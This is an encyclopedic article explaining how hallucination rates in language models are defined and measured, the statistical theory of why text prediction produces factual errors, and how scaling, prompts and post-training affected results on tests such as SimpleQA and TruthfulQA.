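# Hallucination and factual error rates across language model generations

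## What a hallucination rate measures

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Such models run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, so an invented character in a story the user asked for does not count. Hallucinations read as smoothly as true statements. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

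Developers and independent leaderboards publish hallucination rates that vary widely, even for a single model. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a rate of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5, taken from Vectara's leaderboard, which checks summaries against their source documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 on hard factual questions that it had to answer from memory. Both figures can be right because the two tests count different failures and divide by different totals.

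### False about the world, or false to a document

Suppose a model reads the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that someone who works on summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on general knowledge questions would call it true. In a simpler example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document says Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year but contradicts the document.

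The document sense is the older one. According to Liu and colleagues, the word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness to a source. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover factual errors too. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) divides hallucination into two main types, factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination.

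Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify what counts as true (the "reference world"), how much of that the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. A grader can then mark each claim true, false or unknown, and a response counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. If a model writes from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the reference world is the official record, the model sees none of it, and the claim is false because Jon Fosse won. If a model summarizes an article about a company that missed its revenue forecast and writes that the company beat it, the claim is false because it contradicts the article, which is the whole reference world. Outside knowledge doesn't count, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article is not a hallucination.

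Even with this scheme, researchers disagree about details that a summary adds and the article neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues label such details "unknown" and do not count them as hallucinations, whereas summarization researchers traditionally do.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring models against their training data instead. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and a user asks it in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo in 2021. That answer is false, because Paris has hosted the Games since, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. The distinction has some merit, since invented facts and stale facts need different repairs. But outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data (*HalluLens* has to assume that they include Wikipedia). The rates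 that developers and leaderboards publish mostly come from checking answers against the world or a document, and a test of current facts would count the Tokyo answer as an error.

Some papers also classify hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic". An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input. Definitions of "extrinsic" vary. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, it covers statements that cannot be confirmed from the source. Bang and colleagues use it for conflict with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues for conflict with the training data or external reality.

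### Base models, post-training, reasoning and calibration

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) worked this way. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3's users showed the model a pattern to continue, while users of the later chat models could just say what they wanted.

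In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on example dialogues, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good results, until it behaves like an assistant. This can also change how readily the model declines a question.

Reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches a reasoning model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. This helps with some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. A chain of thought is less obviously helpful when the question is about a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

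Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, using SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked models to state a percentage confidence with each answer and found that the models consistently overstated it. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched the chance of the answer being right. Good calibration does not imply much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people tell wet days from dry ones.

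### Three outcomes and the rates built from them

SimpleQA grades answers to short questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect. Advice to look the match up online counts as not attempted.

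A second language model grades the answers, and the borders between the three grades depend on its instructions. Wei and colleagues instruct the grader to mark an incomplete answer as "not attempted" if it contradicts nothing. *Cortex* (2026) also uses SimpleQA but instructs its grader to mark incomplete answers as incorrect. The same answer can therefore count as an abstention in one paper and a hallucination in another. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which revises both the questions and the grader's instructions, lists other sources of disagreement, such as approximately correct numbers and correct answers that include extra material.

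With the grades in hand, the rest is arithmetic. Let *a* be accuracy, meaning correct answers divided by all questions, and let *e* be the error rate, meaning wrong answers divided by all questions. The conditional hallucination rate *h* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

*h* = *e* / (1 − *a*), and therefore *e* = (1 − *a*) × *h*

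The factor 1 − *a* is the share of questions the model does not answer correctly, and *h* is the share of those on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Knowing more lowers 1 − *a*, and abstaining more often when unsure lowers *h*. Jackson and colleagues publish *h* as the "hallucination rate", so the 81% for GPT-5 is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly. Its accuracy was 39%, so it answered about 0.61 × 0.81, or 49%, of all the questions wrongly.

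A net score, *a* − *e*, gives one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and counts an abstention as zero, so guessing raises the score on average only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures, and the last three are calculated from them.

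| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (*a*) | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate (*e*) | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate (*h*) | 75/76 = 99% | 26/78 = 33% |
| Wrong answers among attempted answers | 75/99 = 76% | 26/48 = 54% |
| Net score (*a* − *e*) | −51 points | −4 points |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy places o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, and abstains 51 more times.

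gpt-5-thinking-mini seems to abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong. If o4-mini had withheld 51 of its 99 answers at random, it would have lost about half of its correct ones and ended near 12% accuracy, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini still has 22%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than how often they abstain.

The table also shows that "hallucination rate" has more than one definition. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the rate is 26% as OpenAI defines it (*e*), 33% as Jackson and colleagues define it (*h*), and 54% as Bang and colleagues define it (wrong answers divided by attempted answers).

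The choice of denominator can stretch or squeeze the gap between two models as well. On questions that Bang and colleagues generated from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of its attempts wrong. That looks like a moderate difference. Over all questions, however, the same results give error rates of about 12% and 43%, and the conditional rates come out at 17% and 91%. (GPT-4o also gave many more correct answers, 53% against 32%, which none of these three rates rewards directly.)

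Each of these measures can be misleading. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest has an error rate of zero among its attempts. A model that declines everything has an *h* of zero and a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. *h* can also rise when a model improves. Suppose an old model gets 20% right and 20% wrong and abstains on 60%, and its successor gets 60% right and 15% wrong and abstains on 25%. Errors fall, but *h* rises from 25% to 37.5%, because most of the successor's additional correct answers are to questions on which the old model abstained.

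Partially correct answers count in the denominator of *h*, along with wrong answers and abstentions, but not in the numerator. For example, Jackson and colleagues ask for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct. The formula *e* = (1 − *a*) × *h* still holds, though accuracy, errors and abstentions no longer add to 100%. For a model with 40 correct, 10 partially correct, 30 wrong and 20 abstained answers, *h* is 30/60, or 50%. A stricter grader who marked the partially correct answers wrong would report 40/60, or 67%, and a more lenient one who marked them correct would report 30/50, or 60%.

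### Single claims and whole answers

A short question usually yields one claim, but a biography or a medical explanation contains dozens. For these longer answers, researchers can report either the share of claims that are false (the claim-level rate) or the share of responses with at least one false claim (the response-level rate). Liu and colleagues define hallucination at the response level. Kalai and colleagues do too, but they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for long answers.

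The response-level rate can be much higher than the claim-level rate. If an answer makes ten claims, and each independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are true is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so about 18% of such answers contain at least one error. With fifty claims, about 64% do. If a developer halves the claim-level rate to 1% but the model's answers double in length to twenty claims, the response-level rate stays at about 18%.

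Treating errors as independent is probably a poor simplification, because a model that confuses two people will get several facts wrong at once. If 2% of claims are false and each answer contains ten claims, the share of answers with at least one false claim can be anywhere from 2%, if false claims always come in full sets of ten, to 20%, if no answer has more than one. Converting a claim-level rate into a response-level rate therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

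To calculate a claim-level rate, the text must first be split into claims. In LongWiki, the long-answer part of HalluLens, a language model does this. From one sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, it extracts separate claims about the chrysanthemum design, the white background and the square shape. A model then checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. Because a model being tested could score well by saying very little, Bang and colleagues also measure how many supported claims an answer contains, up to 32. Wikipedia supported 65% of the claims made by Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and 57% of those made by the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, but Sonnet's answers contained more supported claims, and both models had a combined score of 58.5%.

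### The main types of test

Two other kinds of question test for particular weaknesses. TruthfulQA, an older and widely used test, contains questions that invite a model to repeat a popular misconception. HalluLens includes questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, so any detail the model supplies is made up. A model can pass that test by refusing every question, so the result means little without a second test on real things. On Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, the small Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 83% of the time, although every question had an answer.

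Most of these tests also give every error the same weight, whether it is a wrong album date or a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own framework.

| Type of test | What the model works from | What counts as a failure | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience) | Memory only | An answer that contradicts the reference answer | Long answers; use of documents or search |
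| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Memory only | A false answer that people often give | Obscure facts about which no popular error exists |
| Questions about non-existent things (part of HalluLens) | Memory only | Any specific detail about the invented thing | Whether the model also refuses questions it could answer |
| Summaries of a document (Vectara's leaderboard) | A document supplied with the request | A statement that the document does not support | Whether the document is true; what the model knows without it |
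| Long answers, claim by claim (LongWiki) | Memory only | A claim that the reference pages do not support | True claims missing from the reference pages; how errors cluster within answers |
| Questions with web search | Memory and search results | A false or unsupported answer | How much of the result is due to the search engine |
| Confidence tests (the calibration part of SimpleQA) | Memory only | A gap between confidence and accuracy | How much the model knows |

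## Why text prediction produces factual errors

A base model repeats some falsehoods from its training text, but it would produce false statements even if every sentence in that text were true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole sentences this way, choosing a likely name, dish, restaurant and day, will almost always describe a lunch that never happened.

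### How a good predictor comes to invent things

Suppose the training text consists entirely of correct birthday notices. During pretraining, the developer penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the text that came next, and adjusts it to reduce the penalty. New notices will include people who do not appear in the training text. A model that gave such a notice zero probability would incur an infinite penalty, so a good predictor assigns some probability to birthdays it has not seen. Nothing in the training text links a new person to a date, so the best prediction spreads that probability about evenly over the year.

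These probabilities are sensible as forecasts, but the model also uses them to write. When it writes about someone whose birthday wasn't in its training data, it picks one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and Vempala point out that the model is also unlikely to stop and admit that it doesn't know, because its training text doesn't contain such interruptions.

The paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how large the reserve should be. The method is to pick one notice at random from the collection and check whether any other gives the same birthday. None does exactly when that birthday appears only once. So if 20% of the notices are about people mentioned once, about 20% of new notices will be about people the collection does not cover. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appear once, but they are counted to estimate how much is missing.

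Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99%, a base model satisfies

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

Here *s* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and *n* is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities for pieces of information and how often such information occurs in real text. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and that the model writes without a prompt. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that after training no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. This assumption fails if, for example, Alexa Wilkins eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the pattern and will hallucinate less.

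The bound cannot be much stronger. Kalai and Vempala show this with a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most *s*. The model, which has no other use, mostly recites facts from its training data and otherwise produces unseen statements at random.

The predicted error rate depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. References to books and articles usually appear more than once, because even an uncited paper tends to be listed on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason why models must fabricate references, and suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. They also find no statistical reason why models must make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in summaries, which a developer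 can check against the source.

In this framework, a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training text contains it (*Innovation*, 2026). By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

### Writing is at least as hard as checking

Two years later, Kalai and Vempala, with Nachum and Zhang, reached a more general result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of answering yes or no to "Is this output valid?"

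Imagine a test pile in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods, drawn evenly from the set of all of them. Call the number of possible falsehoods |*E*| and the number of possible true statements |*V*|. Any language model can sort this pile. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as invalid otherwise. If *c* is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, then its error rate when it writes is

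*e* ≥ 2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *δ* is the gap between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

Suppose, for example, that the model accepts 10% of the falsehoods as valid and rejects 30% of the true statements. Its sorting error *c* is 20%, because the true and false halves of the pile count equally. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. The rejected true statements put 30% of real text below the threshold, and if the model is calibrated, 30% of its output is also below it. True statements below the threshold can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total output, which is very little when falsehoods are far more numerous, so nearly all of the below-threshold output is false. The total error rate is therefore close to 40% or higher.

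If a person does not appear in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and *c* is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of guessing a date at random.

The bound is informative only if *δ* is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* should be small after ordinary pretraining, because if the two shares differed, the developer could lower the training penalty just by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down. In practice, base models are often calibrated.

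### If 20% of birthdays appear once

The 2025 paper also covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer, both of which the 2023 paper left out. For birthdays, the theorem says that with probability at least 99%

*e* ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* − *δ*

where *n* is now the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by *n*. Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The full formula gives slightly less. The table below works it out for a perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0), together with the error rate that, according to the same theorem, some calibrated model can achieve.

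| Birthday examples in the training text | Error rate of any calibrated model | Error rate that some calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | at least 7.7% | at most 21.2% |
| 100 million | at least 18.0% | at most 20.1% |
| 10 billion | at least 19.3% | at most 20.0% |

If *δ* is 5 percentage points, the lower bounds fall by 5 points. The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that birthdays follow no pattern, and that each date is written in one fixed way. Errors in the training text or several ways of stating a fact would probably cause more factual errors.

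The 20% is a share of examples, and the matching share of people can be very different. If 100 million examples include 20 million people mentioned once and a million celebrities mentioned 80 times each, 95% of the people appear only once, but *s* is 20%. The theorem also assumes that people are asked about in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. Someone who asks mainly about obscure people should expect an error rate far above 20%.

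The 2023 bound is uninformative for this example. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the bound's third term is 300/364, or 82%, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from. The bound is informative only for facts like lunches or citations, which have far more possible falsehoods.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the argument in simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once. This supports the mechanism, but the experimenters controlled how often each fact occurred, which nobody can do for the web.

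### More text and larger models

Some errors should disappear as models improve. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "she" or "he" lies too far back. Kalai and colleagues show that it must get at least half of these cases wrong. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem. OpenAI makes the same point about spelling and parentheses, which follow patterns that a large enough model learns. By contrast, it says, no algorithm could predict a pet's birthday from its photo.

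More training text covers more arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, but it also adds new people and events that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few things are very common and most are rare, as with words in a language, the share that appears exactly once often stays about constant as a collection grows. Doubling the training text may therefore help a model answer many more of the questions on a fixed test while hardly changing its error rate on birthdays in general.

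The theorems set a minimum error rate that depends on the training text and applies to models of any size. Real models also fail to retain some facts that their training text contains, and how many they retain depends heavily on size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned the subjects of each question and its answer, and found that models did better on questions with more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training text.

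Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50, and checked the titles, authors, years and other details automatically. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

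quality = *σ*(*α* log *P* + *β* log *S* + *γ*)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are fitted constants. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation, and between 74% and 94% within a single family of models. Among Meta's Llama models, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22. Across families, ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

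Smith and colleagues suggest that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. They think frequent facts stand out from this noise, which is lower in larger models. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve, but the result fits Kalai and Vempala's suspicion that models invent references because they lack capacity.

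*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about successive generations. Li, of Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 models whose size is public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points with each month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rate at which small models have been catching up on general benchmarks would predict 1.29 points. Li argues that developers can find more compact ways for models to reason, but a model must store a fact such as a founding year outright.

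The fit between size and accuracy is probably somewhat overstated, because Li excluded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. But two studies of small models also found a relation between size and accuracy. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) found that size explained 81% of the variation in factual recall and only about 50% in linguistic competence. *Neurograf v1* (2026) tested five base models from one Romanian family on a 1,000-question quiz over the course of pretraining. Larger models had better final scores, and further training text did not make up for small size indefinitely.

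These results measure how much models can recall, which is accuracy (*a*), but not whether they guess or abstain when they can't recall an answer. Li's scoring treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike. Smith and colleagues told the models to supply ten references without commentary, so a model that could recall only four would have broken the instructions by saying so.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

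In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They treat a model as a program that turns one string of text into another, and say it hallucinates if its output ever differs from the correct one. They number all such models, including each model at every stage of its training, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer must instead differ from the outputs of all models up to that number, every model is wrong infinitely often. The list already includes larger models and those with more training data, so the result applies to them too.

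The argument is valid, but Xu and colleagues construct the "correct answers" to contradict the models, and the theorem gives no error rate for questions that people ask, such as those about birthdays or citations. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all answers, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes that position. The theorem matters more in practice for tasks that need more computation than a model performs. Listing every string of length *n* in a two-letter alphabet takes exponentially many steps, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail once *n* is large enough.

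The theorem also depends on the model having to answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their result does not cover models that consult an outside database. Kalai and colleagues describe an easily built system that makes no errors. It answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A later result by Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) has the same limit. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, they construct collections of formal languages for which no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below a chosen level, but the algorithms they consider must produce a string at every step.

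Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their bound implies that a model without errors must have a large *δ*, so it can't match the distribution of its training text. In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. Post-training can also move a model away from pure prediction, though tests that give no credit for "I don't know" reward guessing.

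A system that answers only from a fixed list is of little use as a chatbot. A useful model has to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest, and greater knowledge does not always make this easier. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly.

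## TruthfulQA: larger models did worse, then better

A base model has little information about a birthday that appears once in the training text, whereas popular misconceptions are a problem because the text repeats the false answer many times. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on such misconceptions and found that the larger models of the time mostly did worse than the smaller ones. Later models did much better, but whether they also became more truthful depends on what counted as a true answer and on what had changed in the models.

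### Imitative falsehoods

When Lin and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 where fortune cookies originated, it answered China, a common but false belief. They call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely because people often write it. They contrast it with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model that predicts text better should make fewer multiplication mistakes, but should also get better at reproducing what people write about fortune cookies. Lin and colleagues therefore expected "inverse scaling", in which performance gets worse as models grow.

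TruthfulQA's three authors wrote all 817 questions, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. They started with questions they thought some people would get wrong, tried them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. The filtering probably makes the largest GPT-3 look worse than it should next to the smaller versions. But on the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest.

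In the main version of the test, the model writes its own answer. The default prompt contains six ordinary questions with answers, one of which is "I have no comment". The authors graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave every answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score, and counted an answer as truthful if it scored 0.5 or more.

This standard is lenient towards answers that assert nothing. "I have no comment" gets full marks for truth, and so does answering "What happens if you smash a mirror?" with "You smash a mirror." Even answering "Why do veins appear blue?" with "No" scores 0.5 and passes. Lin and colleagues therefore graded informativeness separately and reported how many answers were both truthful and informative.

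For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Of these answers, 94% were truthful and 87% were truthful and informative. TruthfulQA estimates that readers would dispute 2% to 6% of its gradings, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

### Results by model size

Lin and colleagues tested four model families. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are OpenAI's, and GPT-Neo/J is a variant of GPT-3 trained on different text. UnifiedQA has a different architecture, and its developers had already fine-tuned it to answer questions. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

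| Model and parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 35.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% | 18% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 89.8% | 20.8% | 23% |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
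| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% | 22% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 28% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 16% |
| UnifiedQA, 220 million | 56.9% | 51.2% | 8.6% | 17% |
| UnifiedQA, 770 million | 49.7% | 62.3% | 12.2% | 20% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 54.0% | 64.5% | 19.1% | 30% |

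In every family, the largest model was less truthful than the smallest but gave more answers that were both truthful and informative. This was possible because small models often gave irrelevant or empty answers, which count as truthful. About 23% of the smallest GPT-3's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 2% for the largest, where informative falsehoods mostly replaced these answers. This is worse for users, since the error rate rose from 63% to 80%. But when the models did give an informative answer, the larger ones were about as likely to be right as the smaller ones, or somewhat more likely.

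The free-answer results are weaker evidence for imitation than the falling truthfulness scores suggest. The multiple-choice version is better evidence because a model can't raise its score by saying nothing. Lin and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the true and false reference answers, and scored the model by the share that went to the true ones. The largest GPT-Neo/J scored 12% lower than the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

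TruthfulQA also tested whether odd phrasing explained why larger models were less truthful. It changed one to three words in each control question, which kept the question's form but removed the misconception. The largest GPT-3 said broomsticks can be used for flying, but when asked about mops, it said cleaning floors. On these control questions, truthfulness rose with size in all four model families. Rewording the original questions made little difference, and GPT-3 gave goldfish a three-second memory under either wording. GPT-Neo/J also became less truthful with size, although TruthfulQA had not filtered any questions against it.

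Together these checks make it unlikely that grammar or format caused the decline. Lin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out other weaknesses related to the questions' meaning. The control questions are also easier, but difficulty alone would not explain why larger models did worse than smaller ones.

### Later base models and U-shaped scaling

Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that a GPT-3 five times larger would score dramatically better, and they thought prompts and fine-tuning were more promising. Within months they added results for newer models to their paper. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind trained on more heavily filtered text, improved with size on the multiple-choice version. InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3, also improved with size, but very slowly. If its trend continued linearly, a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score 48%, compared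 with 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues did not expect progress to be that slow, and they had only three data points per model.

Truthfulness rose more clearly with size in Meta's LLaMA base models. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that 26% of answers were truthful at 7 billion parameters, 31% at 13 billion, 36% at 30 billion and 45% at 65 billion. Part of this rise comes from answers that assert little. Between the smallest and largest models, the share of true but uninformative answers rose from 3% to 14%, while the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 24% to 31%. In GPT-3, the share of true but uninformative answers had fallen as model size increased.

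These figures can be compared only when they come from the same set of tests. Meta's own paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reports 33% for the 7-billion-parameter model listed above at 26%. That gap is larger than some of the differences between generations.

Researchers use the term U-shaped scaling for performance that falls as models get larger and then recovers. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested those 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the original contest results. Performance was U-shaped on six tasks, improved steadily with size on one, and kept getting worse on four.

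One of the six involves a simple rule of logic: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false. PaLM's accuracy was 100% with 1 billion parameters, 0% with 8 billion, 58% with 62 billion and 76% with 540 billion. The largest model on a U-shaped curve can therefore still make many errors and score below the smallest.

Wei, Kim and colleagues cite TruthfulQA as an earlier example of a U-shaped curve. They tentatively suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do an easier, wrong task, while the largest models can ignore it and do the right one, but they did not test this explanation. In TruthfulQA, the wrong task would presumably be repeating what people usually say. McKenzie and colleagues find the explanation more convincing for tasks with a distracting easier problem than for tasks where the training text itself contains the error. They put TruthfulQA in the second group,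 which they call "unwanted imitation", and say it is harder to predict how more scale will affect these tasks.

Larger models may also have improved partly because they learned more from the many web pages that debunk popular myths. That would make the true answer available to the model, but not necessarily the one it is most likely to write. Prompts and post-training could then make the true answer more likely.

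### Prompts and post-training

A base model continues the kind of text it receives, so the prompt can matter more than size. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 a "helpful" prompt about a Professor Smith, who is told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Truthful answers rose from 20% to 58%. A "harmful" prompt with sample answers from a conspiracy theorist reduced them to 13%. The difference between these two prompts was larger than the difference between any two sizes in the same model family.

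Most of the improvement from the helpful prompt came from GPT-3 declining to answer more often. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only 3 points, from 18% to 21%. Since that share did not fall even though GPT-3 gave far fewer informative answers, the answers it withheld were mainly wrong ones.

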